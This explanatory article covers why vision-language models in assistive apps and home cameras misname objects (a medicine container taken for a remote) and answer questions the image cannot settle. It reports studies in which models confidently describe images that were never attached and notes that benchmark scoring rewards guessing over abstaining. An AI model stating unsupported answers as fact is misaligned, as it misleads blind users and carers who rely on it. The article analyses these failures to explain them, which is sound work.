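# Object misrecognition and guessing by vision-language models in assistive monitoring

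## What happens when a camera assistant takes a medicine container for a remote control?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and replies in text or speech. Companies now build these models into phone apps, smart glasses and home cameras. One use is assistive monitoring, where a camera and a model help someone who cannot easily check something themselves. Blind people use these tools to find out what is in front of them, and families use them to watch over an older parent. The models sometimes misidentify objects, and they sometimes answer questions even when the image doesn't show the answer.

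Suppose a camera in an older woman's living room photographs her sofa. A long, dark medicine container with its lid closed lies on the arm, and the model describes it as a remote control. Her son, who is at work, then types "Has she taken her pills?" and gets a reply within seconds.

The case is invented, but people do want to ask whether a relative has taken their medicine. Researchers at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte built LLAVIDAL, a model that analyses video of daily activities at home, which the university presented under the title *Hey Siri, did my dad take his medicine?* The project's leader, Srijan Das, took up the problem years after his father fell ill in India while Das was living in the United States.

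### From the picture to the answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on vision-language models, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. The encoder turns the picture into something the language model can process. The language model is the same kind of text-predicting network that runs a chatbot.

Most current encoders work on small squares of the image, called patches. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the exact steps for one recent family of models. The software first resizes the photo to fit within a limit of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 visual tokens. (A token is one unit of the language model's input. A text token is a word or part of a word, and a visual token is a list of numbers that represents part of the picture.) The software then cuts the photo into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The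 encoder turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers, using information from the rest of the image as well. Finally, the software merges the vectors in blocks of three by three, so each visual token covers 48 by 48 pixels.

With a budget of 280 tokens, the resizing rule shrinks a camera frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 1,056 by 576, which makes 22 × 12 = 264 tokens. A container on the sofa that measured 90 by 40 pixels in the original frame now measures about 50 by 21, less than half the area of the 48-by-48 square that each token covers. The language model receives only a few vectors that blend the container with the upholstery around it. This loss of detail is one of several reasons why a model may misname the container. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no separate encoder and converts each square with a single matrix multiplication, but its language model also receives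 one vector per square.

The software passes video to the model in the same way, as a set of frames it has picked. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025), a study of stroke rehabilitation, treats the models as question-answering systems that take frames and a written prompt and return free text. If the woman swallows her pills between two of the frames, the model receives no image of it.

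The visual tokens and the words of the question then form one stream. The model's task, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) sets it out for a typical design, is to continue the stream with text. Training scores the model only on the text tokens it predicts, and the image tokens do not count towards the score. If *v* stands for the visual tokens, *x* for the question and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the model computes

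$$p(y \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, v, x)$$

The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the picture, the question and what it has already written. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Suppose the description so far reads "On the sofa arm lies a" and the model gives "remote" a probability of 0.5 and "pill" 0.3, with the rest spread over other words. Software that always picks the most likely token will write "remote". The son can't see that "pill" had a probability of 0.3, because he reads the same sentence he would have read if "remote" had been at 0.99.

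This calculation does not require a check that the picture holds enough evidence. The probabilities at each step add up to one across the whole vocabulary (262,000 entries in Gemma 4), so there is always a next token to pick. The model outputs "I can't tell from this picture" only if training has made that response likely in that context. Gemma's developers include training examples with hedging and refusals, and they report that this improves the models' scores on factual accuracy.

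According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the usual training never covers what a model should do when the image is missing or unrelated to the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 questions about images without attaching any, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Developers can train a model to decline or build a check around it, but they have to add these safeguards deliberately.

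### The wrong name and the unsupported answer

The supposed case contains two errors, and either can occur without the other.

Once the model has written "remote control", every later word depends on that text as well as on the picture, so the model might keep treating the container as a remote control. It could then reply, "No, there is no medicine in the room, so she has not taken her pills." The statement about the room is false because the model misnamed the container. The conclusion about her pills would not follow even if that statement were true, since she could have taken them and put the container away.

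Even a model that recognises the container correctly may reply "Yes, she has taken her pills", because having medicine within reach often goes together with taking it. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of errors in video models, calls this pattern "object-action fabrication", in which an object is present and the model reports an action that the footage does not show. Better recognition or a sharper photograph would not fix this, because one photograph of a closed container cannot show whether someone took a pill that morning.

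A model can also mistake the container for a remote control and do no harm, at least for this question, if it then replies that it cannot tell whether she took her pills. A model that replies "Yes" may be right by luck, but the son would be just as badly informed about how far to trust the next "Yes".

The table fixes the terms for these errors, with examples from the same living room.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
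|---|---|---|
| Misrecognition | Naming an object that is present as something else | "A remote control lies on the sofa arm", when the object is a medicine container |
| Object hallucination | Describing an object that is not in the image at all | "A glass of water stands on the side table", when the table is bare |
| Unanswerable question | A question that the available image or video does not contain the evidence to settle | "Has she taken her pills?", with one photo of a closed container |
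| Unsupported answer | An answer that the image does not give enough evidence for, whether or not it happens to be right | "She has probably taken them, since the container is out" |
| Guess | An unsupported answer stated without any sign of doubt | "Yes, she has taken her pills" |
| Abstention | Declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient | "I can't tell from this picture whether she has taken them" |

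Whether a question can be answered depends on the footage as well as the wording. The single photo is enough to answer "Is there something on the sofa arm?", while "Has she taken her pills?" may become answerable with a clear recording of the whole morning.

Researchers use different terms for these errors, which matters when comparing their figures. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) separates the first two rows of the table, calling an object that does not exist an "existence hallucination" and treating a cat labelled as a dog as an error of "category". In *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025), "category hallucination" means an error in classifying an object. *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same phrase covers both wrongly named and non-existent objects,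 and other work in which "object hallucination" means any object in the text that is absent from the image. Read literally, that last definition also covers the remote control, since there is none in the room. Whether a published hallucination rate includes misrecognitions therefore depends on the definition used.

### Asking about a picture and watching a home

Assistive products use these models in two ways. In one, a person points a camera at something and asks about it. In the other, a camera runs by itself, and the system reports events or answers questions about them afterwards.

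Blind people and people with low vision are the main users of camera assistants that answer questions on request. In the app Be My Eyes, an assistant called Be My AI describes a photo within seconds and answers follow-up questions about it. Reading product labels is among the app's most popular uses. Users can also call a sighted volunteer by live video, with an average wait of under ten seconds. In its launch post, *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023), the company told users to expect some hallucinations and wrong answers, and suggested checking results with a volunteer.

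Google announced a similar tool, Guided vision, in September 2026. *September Android Drop* (Kay, 2026) lists reading the fine print on food labels and identifying household objects among the tool's uses. A voice tells the user how to move the camera if the object is out of frame. A footnote warns that Guided vision can make mistakes and is not intended as a medical device. A medicine container is both a household object and a medical one, so a case like the one on the sofa arm fits a listed use but may also fall under the warning.

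Aira has connected blind customers with trained human assistants for more than a decade, and it now offers AI help on phones and Meta's smart glasses. Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026) reports that Aira is keeping its few hundred human agents because some tasks, such as working out how many stairs are left, are still too hard for the AI.

The person who asked usually gets the wrong answer just as they are about to act on it. They may keep looking for medicine that is already in their hand if they are told it is a remote control, or take the wrong medicine or dose if the assistant misreads the label. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, notes that a hallucinated answer is merely inconvenient in an ordinary consumer app but can cause physical harm when it concerns a medication dose. Because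 the person is in the room, they can feel the object, take another picture or call a volunteer, but only if something in the answer gives them a reason to.

Camera assistants that monitor a home mostly serve people who are somewhere else. Ivan Mun, founder of the Singapore company behind the ELLO care camera, said in an interview that many carers already rely on ordinary home cameras, but these send so many motion alerts that carers start to ignore the ones that matter (Ageless Online, *Giving caregivers peace of mind*, 2026). ELLO is meant to send an alert only for events such as a fall, a faint or a person with dementia wandering off. A carer can also text it a question like "What's dad doing right now?" In its press release, the company promises an alert within 60 seconds and a daily summary (Asia News Network, *Hello Ello launches with AI care camera*, 2026).

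The large home-camera makers sell comparable features to everyone. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the software writes a description of each recorded event, compiles a "Home Brief" every evening and lets subscribers search their video history in plain language. Google's launch post, *Gemini for Home*, includes the sample question "Did I leave the car door open?" Like the question about the pills, it is about a past event or state, and the system must find evidence for the answer in whatever it recorded.

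Amazon's camera brand Ring uses a vision-language model to write its alerts. Its help page, *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)*, states that a description covers only the first few seconds of a motion event, and that poor lighting or distant objects can make it inaccurate. If the woman walks to the sofa, sits down and takes her pills a minute later, the description may mention only the walking. The *Xiaomi MiMo-VL-Miloco Technical Report* (2025) presents a more specialised model, which Xiaomi trained to recognise activities and gestures in homes. It has seven billion parameters and is small enough to run on local hardware.

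Systems with memory add another difficulty because they may answer from text instead of images. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for smart glasses whose intended users include people with low vision or memory problems. The software converts video from the glasses into a log of short, timestamped descriptions. For questions about much earlier events, a smaller text-only model summarises stretches of the log, and the main model receives the most relevant summaries along with material from the minutes around the event. If the log records a medicine container as "remote control on sofa arm", a search for medicine will miss it, and the text-only model has no image with which to correct the name. Google's Find Hub avoids this problem because the user, not a model interpreting a scene, tells the phone where the passport is.

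When a monitoring system gets the pills wrong, it mostly harms the mother rather than her son. A false "Yes" means that she misses a dose and nobody reminds her. A false "No" may be worse, since her son may phone and persuade her to take the same dose twice. He cannot look at the sofa arm himself, and the written descriptions are meant to save him from opening every clip. ELLO attaches a short video to each alert, so a carer can check a reported fall. But if the system misses a fall, it sends no alert and the carer has no clip to check.

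## Why do the models mistake one household object for another?

A model can mistake a medicine container for a remote control if the object takes up too few pixels, if the encoder loses the details that distinguish the two, or if the language model doesn't use those details. The model's expectations can also cause the mistake, because a long, dark object on a sofa arm is usually a remote. Recent studies have found errors from each of these causes, but they differ on which matters most.

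### Too few pixels

The container in the earlier example measured 90 by 40 pixels in the frame. Across a room it would appear much smaller. A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a width of 2 × 4 × tan 45° = 8 metres at a distance of 4 metres. If its frames are 1,920 pixels wide, each metre takes up 240 pixels, and a container 6 cm across spans about 14.

If the software then shrinks the frame to a width of 768 pixels, a metre spans 96 pixels and the container about 6. Many encoders use patches 14 pixels wide, so the container covers less than half the width of one patch. At that size, the image can show that something dark lies on the sofa arm, but not whether it has buttons or a lid.

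Current services often shrink images less than this. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measured how several of them process an image before the model receives it. By the rules it reports, the newer Claude models, and the OpenAI models tested at the default setting, receive a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at full size. But a Claude token covers 28 by 28 pixels and an OpenAI patch covers 32 by 32, so the container still spans only about half a token. Gemini's default setting divides any image into at most 1,120 tokens, so the container spans about a third of a token.

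An object smaller than a token is not necessarily invisible. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, express an object's size in tokens per side:

$$S = \frac{m\,s}{t}$$

Here *m* is the object's size in pixels in the original image, *s* is the factor by which the software rescales the image, and *t* is the side length of a token in pixels. For the container, in a frame sent to Claude without shrinking, *S* = 14 × 1 / 28 = 0.5.

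Shi and his co-authors showed each model a picture of a target and asked it to locate every copy in a larger image. The value of *S* at which a model found half the targets ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28. Newer models needed a lower *S*. On the same token grid, Gemini 3.8 needed 0.76 tokens per side to find 90% of the targets with 90% of its marks correct, and Gemini 4 needed 0.29.

So a current model would often detect that something lies on the sofa arm. Naming the object is harder than locating a symbol, because the model has no reference picture to match and must choose among all the things the object could be. A model also needs more pixels to distinguish fine differences in shape than to detect that an object is present. In *Do You See Me* (2025), a model could detect a one-degree rotation in objects at least four patches wide, but not in objects up to two patches wide. A medicine container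 differs from a remote by much more than a one-degree rotation, so those thresholds don't apply directly.

Models also misidentify objects well above these sizes. In one set of everyday scenes that Vohra and Xu used, the object in question had a median size of 36 pixels across its shorter side. The Claude and Gemini models could read printed letters less than half that tall, but their accuracy on the scenes still rose by 8 to 18 percentage points when the researchers also sent the photo cut into tiles. Restoring pixels lost when a photo is shrunk explains only part of such gains. Claude received the photo at full size for 304 of the study's 601 questions, and on those the tiles still added 12.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers believe tiles also help because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo.

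Clutter can have a similar effect. When Shi and colleagues added more targets without changing their size, the open model Qwen3-VL found both targets when there were two, but only 22% of them when there were 96. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found all 96, so the best models are losing this weakness faster than the small ones that run on home hardware.

Enlarging a frame after the software has shrunk it does not restore the container's label, because interpolation adds no information. Only a crop from the original frame or a closer photo can supply the missing detail.

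### What encoders learn from captions

Many vision-language models use an encoder of the CLIP type, which learns by matching images with captions. Training turns each image and each caption into a vector and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(I, T) = \frac{f_I \cdot f_T}{\lVert f_I \rVert \, \lVert f_T \rVert}$$

Training adjusts the network until an image's vector is closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions.

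This method favours differences that captions mention. Suppose two web photos have the caption "our new grey sofa", but one sofa has a remote on its arm and the other has a medicine container. Matching the photos to their captions does little to train the encoder to tell the two photos apart. Visibly different objects can therefore end up with similar vectors, but it is hard to predict which household objects this will affect.

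The language model can make up for some of the vision encoder's weaknesses. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) experimented on three models with CLIP encoders by blocking parts of self-attention, the mechanism through which tokens exchange information. They found that CLIP's output, despite its known limits, contains meaning that the language model can use directly. When the visual tokens carried less information about their surroundings, the language model could largely recover the loss. It can't recover a detail that the encoder has discarded altogether. Not all models depend on CLIP; the Qwen developers, for example, train their own encoder.

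### Rare objects

Models also train on fewer examples of some objects than of others. In *From Head to Tail*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2025) counted what appears in the data used to teach LLaVA-1.5, an influential open model from 2023, to answer questions about images. The rarest 98% of object types accounted for only 10% of the training examples. On average across words, objects, pairs of objects and types of question, the rarest 97.25% of entries accounted for 13.75% of the examples.

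The model's wrong answers on two standard tests were concentrated among the rarer entries. When the researchers removed some of the common examples and generated new ones for the rare entries, average performance across eleven tests rose by a relative 4.36%, without increasing the amount of data. This suggests that rarity caused some of the errors, though its average effect was modest.

COCO, the photo collection behind much of this research, has labels for 80 kinds of object, including remote controls but not medicine containers. Current models train on far larger and more varied collections, which surely include some pill boxes, but remote controls may well still be more common in them.

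### Recognition under changed conditions

*Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (Tavella, Mearns and Cangelosi, 2025) ran a controlled test of how far recognition depends on an object's familiar look. The test used ten real tools, including pliers, tweezers and a hammer, and ten 3D-printed plastic items, including a screwdriver, a frying pan and several bolts. A camera on a robot arm photographed them from directly above and then from a circle of viewpoints. Software cut each object out of the images, and six models, including BLIP-2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, described it in at most 15 tokens.

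On average, the generated descriptions matched a person's more closely for the real tools than for the printed items, on all six measures of wording that the researchers kept. Viewing the objects from above, BLIP-2 named the right kind of tool for at least seven of the ten real objects, but for only about half of the printed ones. It called metal tweezers a pair of scissors and a green printed screwdriver "a green hat". As the viewpoint changed, its descriptions of a black wing bolt included a bird and a gun.

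The two sets contain different objects, which weakens the comparison. A wing bolt may be harder to name than a hammer whatever its material, so printing alone may not explain the gap. The similarity scores also reward matching words, so a caption can lose points for using a synonym.

Tavella and colleagues also used CLIP to score how well each caption fitted its image. For the printed objects, the human descriptions and BLIP-2's captions, which were often wrong, both averaged 0.31. The researchers dropped the measure because it did not separate good captions from bad ones. This fits the idea that caption matching can be too coarse to distinguish a screwdriver from a hat, although the unusual robot photos may also have contributed to the equal scores.

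The models do better with everyday objects in ordinary rooms than with printed bolts. *VisionAssist* (2026), which describes a phone assistant, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten everyday objects in a home and an office, with five photos of each object. The model found the requested object in 42 of 50 photos (84%), including all five photos of the remote control and four of the bottle. Most failures occurred in clutter or poor light. The app told the model which object to look for, which is easier than naming an unknown object. The study does not report what the model took the missed objects for.

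### When the room outweighs the object

Objects tend to occur in typical places, so a model can often identify an object from its surroundings. This becomes a problem when the object is out of place. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) took 50 questions about whether an object was in a photo, half with the answer "yes" and half "no", and changed the object each question asked about while keeping the photo and the correct answer the same. For example, a question about a baseball bat on a baseball field was changed to ask about a vehicle that was also there, and a question about a truck in a rural scene was changed to ask about a sheep, where the photo showed only a cow.

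Four models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones. F1 falls when a model misses objects or reports absent ones, and random guessing would score about 50. In another example, GPT-5 found the mouse in an office photo but missed a prominent train.

Visual difficulty could explain part of the drop, because the new objects may be smaller or less distinct than the ones they replaced. The researchers rule it out on the grounds that the photos are identical. Their larger test of 2,000 questions is a better check because it sorts the objects that are present by size. GPT-5 found 78% of small objects in an ordinary benchmark and 68% in the one with unexpected objects. For large objects the figures were 94% and 84%. Both size and setting therefore matter, and neither alone explains the results. All these questions ask whether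 an object is present, so a miss does not show that the model would have called the train something else.

Bayes' rule shows how a setting can override an image. Write *R* for "the object is a remote control", *M* for "it is a medicine container" and *E* for the visual evidence:

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid M)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which reflect how often each object turns up on a sofa arm. The second compares how likely each object is to produce an image like this one.

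Suppose remotes are 20 times as common there as medicine containers, and the blurred shape is four times as likely to come from a medicine container as from a remote. Although the shape is evidence for medicine, the odds are still 20 × 1/4 = 5 to 1 in favour of the remote, a probability of about 83%. A close-up that shows the lid and label might be 200 times as likely to come from a medicine container. The odds would then be 20 × 1/200, or 10 to 1 in favour of medicine.

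With these numbers, "remote control" is a sensible answer to the blurred image and would be right five times out of six. But the prior is wrong for this home. If the woman leaves her medicine on the sofa arm every morning, the prior odds there might be even, and the same weak evidence would favour medicine by 4 to 1. The model's expectations come from millions of other people's living rooms, so its answers won't reflect her habits unless someone gives it that information.

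This calculation explains why low resolution and strong expectations cause the most errors when they occur together, although vision-language models do not carry it out explicitly. As resolution falls, the evidence moves closer to 1 to 1, where the name depends only on the prior.

There is also more direct evidence that an answer about an object may depend on the rest of the picture. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced which visual tokens affect a model's answers and found that the influential ones often lie outside the object's region. The model may be relying on context, or its encoder may be storing information about the object in neighbouring tokens, which is possible because each token draws on the whole image.

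Some of a model's expectations come from text it was trained on before any images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models on text alone before connecting them to an image encoder. In one experiment they trained 16 models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single type of source, such as code, law or food. The models that scored best on vision-centred questions were trained on text rich in reasoning, such as mathematics, or in visual description, such as writing about the arts. The ability to perceive things came from broad and varied text rather than one identifiable source, and it depended more on the encoder and later training with images than the ability to reason about them did.

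Han and colleagues use "visual priors" to mean useful knowledge about the visual world, and they expressly distinguish this from a Bayesian prior, but the two are probably related. Training on text that often places remotes on sofas can help a model recognise a remote half hidden under a cushion, but it may also make the model more likely to answer "remote" when the object is something else. If this is right, developers can't just remove these expectations, because recognition depends on them. In extreme cases, a model may have nothing else to go on, as when it describes an image that nobody attached.

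### Evidence that the model holds but does not use

When a model misidentifies an object, its visual tokens may lack the information needed to identify the object, or they may contain that information but it doesn't affect the answer. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the wrong answer alone, so they use a probe, a small separate classifier trained to recover a fact from the model's internal vectors.

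Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, applied this method to two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL. They asked the models about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photos. Their probe uses the language model's output layer to turn each visual token into a ranking of words, then measures whether the correct word, such as "glass", ranks above alternatives such as "wood" in the object's region. A second probe checks for evidence of the object itself. In these models the image comes before the question, so the question's wording can't have influenced the visual tokens.

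By this measure, the visual tokens contained the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's. A probe can make mistakes, so the researchers also derived a lower bound. Let *μ* be the true share of wrong answers in which the evidence was present:

$$\mu \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds no evidence in the original image})}{P(\text{probe finds no evidence in the degraded image})}$$

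Both probabilities cover only the questions that the model got wrong. The degraded image has noise over the object and stands in for an image in which the evidence is missing. If the probe still detects evidence in the degraded image, it is detecting evidence too readily, and both the denominator and the bound decrease. The bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

The team then increased the attention from text tokens to the object's region. This corrected 25.2% of the wrong answers for which the probe had found evidence, and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the supposedly avoidable errors remained. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and naming the colour of a known object is a different task from identifying an object.

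Other studies have similar findings. According to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), the language model first refines the visual information it receives. On tasks that require outlining objects, that information builds up over the first two thirds of the layers and then drops steeply. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) could read the evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers of three models, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers. Many answers also stayed the same, and still counted as correct, as the researchers blurred the image further. The models probably did not need the fine detail in those cases.

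*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines six models, mainly on images where changes had little effect on the answer. A simple probe could usually detect from the encoder's output whether an image had been altered, yet the model's top word choice changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Detecting a change in an image is much easier than identifying an object in it, so this result is weaker evidence than the study of colour and material.

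The strongest link between unused visual evidence and expectations comes from pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that all ten models in the study encoded the visual difference between the blue banana and a yellow one. How strongly they encoded it barely predicted whether they would answer correctly (0.528, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Accuracy depended on whether the visual answer clearly outscored the expected one in the final layer. A strong expectation may therefore be why visual evidence goes unused, so both explanations could be true.

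Instructions can also change what a model does with visible evidence. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about COCO photos with several possible cars. The models gave a single answer in 95.8% to 100% of cases. When the prompt told them to list the candidates first, the rate fell to between 10% and 85%, depending on the model. Marking the candidates in the image made little difference for four of the five. But when the researchers combined the marks with instructions to inspect, judge and then decide, the rate fell to between 8.5% and 12% for all five.

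The marks were the same in both conditions, so the added steps produced the improvement. But a model that picks one car may be following the convention that "the car" means the most prominent one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about models answering too early than about models misnaming objects.

### Telling the explanations apart

A close-up of the container would probably correct the answer, but it would not reveal the cause of the mistake, because it adds pixels and removes both the sofa and the clutter from view at the same time. Bayes' rule also implies that a close-up would help whether the mistake came from a weak image or a strong prior.

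Shi and colleagues measured some of these effects separately in models that zoom into drawings. Enlarging the targets raised GPT-5.6's F1 by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while reducing the amount of content without enlarging it gave no significant gain. On natural photos, however, splitting the image without enlarging anything raised F1 for small objects by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Which effect matters more evidently depends on the kind of picture.

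An experiment on misrecognition would need a medicine container and a remote control of similar size and colour. Researchers could paste identical pixels of each into photos of a sofa arm and a bathroom shelf, at several sizes, and ask the model to name the object. They could then probe the visual tokens and increase attention to the object. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Names in the two settings | Probe of the visual tokens | More attention to the object |
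|---|---|---|---|
| Poor seeing | The model confuses the objects in both directions, wherever they are | Cannot tell the objects apart | Changes little |
| Strong prior | Containers become remotes on the sofa, and remotes become medicine on the shelf | May or may not tell them apart | Helps only if the tokens hold enough evidence |
| Unused evidence | Errors occur even when the object is large and clear | Tells the objects apart | Corrects many of the errors |

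The existing studies each cover part of this design. Li and colleagues changed how well the object fitted the scene, and Veikherman and colleagues probed the models, but neither study did both.

One result from the latter study suggests that the cause of the error depends on distance. As the researchers added noise over the object, the share of LLaVA's original errors in which the probe found evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%. Unused evidence can therefore explain most errors when the object is clear, but few when it is not. A container that spans 14 pixels in a wall camera's frame is closer to the noisy case, so the most likely cause is poor perception, with the prior supplying the name "remote control". When someone holds the same container up to a phone, the details are probably in the visual tokens, and a wrong name is more likely to come from how the language model weighs them.

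## Why does a model guess when it cannot tell?

When a picture is too unclear to tell a medicine container from a remote control, a model often names one of the two instead of indicating that the object is unclear. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this partly to how developers test their models. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. The paper is mainly about text, but its argument applies to any question that a grader marks right or wrong.

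### What a test rewards

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

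Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers gives the first model 70 and the second 76, although the second also gave 24 wrong answers.

Kalai and his co-authors checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades the replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details. Tests with images can be stricter. When Asadi and colleagues ran three image benchmarks for their "mirage" study, their prompts required the models to select exactly one option.

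The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for mistakes and tell the model the price. The instructions would name a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)\,t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only if the chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points if it answers, so it should abstain. With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the same model should answer because it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points.

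Conversely, if a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, the rule sets the threshold at *c*/(1 + *c*). The son who asks about his mother's pills might think a false "Yes" is 99 times as bad as a true one is useful. He would then want the model to answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. For a question about whether the television is on, a threshold of 50% might be enough.

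### Objections to the scoring argument

The algebra shows what a model would do to maximise its score, but it doesn't show that benchmarks made today's models guess. Developers don't usually train directly on the benchmarks they report, but they choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark results, and some of their training uses the same all-or-nothing scoring. Scoring is therefore a plausible cause of guessing, but finding out how much of the guessing it explains would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

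Another objection is that guessing starts before a model is graded. Kalai and colleagues agree, and half of their theory covers pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Even if that text contained no errors, the model would make some, especially about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. They use scoring to explain why further training doesn't stop the guessing.

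The pretraining theory explains less about guessing from photographs. It grew out of an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, a "fact" is a statement that the source documents could contain. The 2025 version adds questions and "I don't know" responses. No training text records whether a particular woman took her pills this morning, so a model can learn this only from the camera.

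Kalai and colleagues dispute the view of some researchers that hallucination is inevitable. They argue that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and decline all others. It would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use to someone who wants a room described. They also argue that search will not solve the problem, because the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The same would apply to a home camera that searches its log for pills and finds no entry.

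The threshold rule has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. It treats all wrong answers as equally bad, although a false "No" about the pills may do more harm than a false "Yes". It leaves out useful replies between an answer and a refusal, such as "It looks like a remote, but I can't see any buttons" or a request for a closer photo. And it works only if the model's estimate of *p* is roughly right.

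### Answers about images that nobody sent

The mirage experiments of March 2026 are harder to explain by scoring alone, because the models had no visual evidence. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, such as what number a license plate showed or what a handwritten note said. They sent the questions without the pictures to seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and also tested some of the models with their reasoning turned down.

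On average, models confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time, and they gave specific details. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate number, counted 98 people in a crowd, and transcribed a note as a reminder to check the expiry date on the milk. Asked what language a newspaper was in, it answered Spanish at its normal setting and Chinese with less reasoning. A blind person whose photo fails to upload could likewise hear an invented label, with no sign that the app never received the picture.

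GPT-5 judged the replies and counted as a mirage every one that neither mentioned a missing image nor showed any uncertainty. A vague reply could therefore count the same as a detailed invention, which may raise the rates somewhat. The examples still leave little doubt that the behaviour is real.

The study also tested models on benchmarks without the images. Its mirage score is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Across six benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

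The mirage score counts lucky guesses, so a high score doesn't show that the images hardly mattered. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, which random guessing would answer correctly half the time. If a model is right 70% of the time with the images, random guessing without them would give a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%. On a microscopy benchmark with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1 was right on 61.5% of questions with the images and 43.8% without. Choosing at random among five options would give 20%. So roughly 20 percentage points could come from luck, another 24 from clues in the question and its options, and 18 from the image.

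The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark they filtered. On the remaining questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% correctly with the images, down from 76.0% on the full set. The models therefore do use images, but they can also answer without them, and the wording of a reply doesn't reveal whether the model used the image.

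One comparison suggests that a mirage differs from an ordinary guess. Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried, and in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, than when nobody mentioned the missing image. They think the model works more cautiously when it is told to guess. The extra instruction may also have changed the result in other ways, for example by asking for a reason, and they did not examine the model's internals to find out.

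### Why training lets a model ignore the picture

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* gives a mathematical reason for mirages. Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the answers in its training data. For a question *Q*, an image *V* and an answer *A*, the most that the image can take off the loss is

$$I(V;A \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

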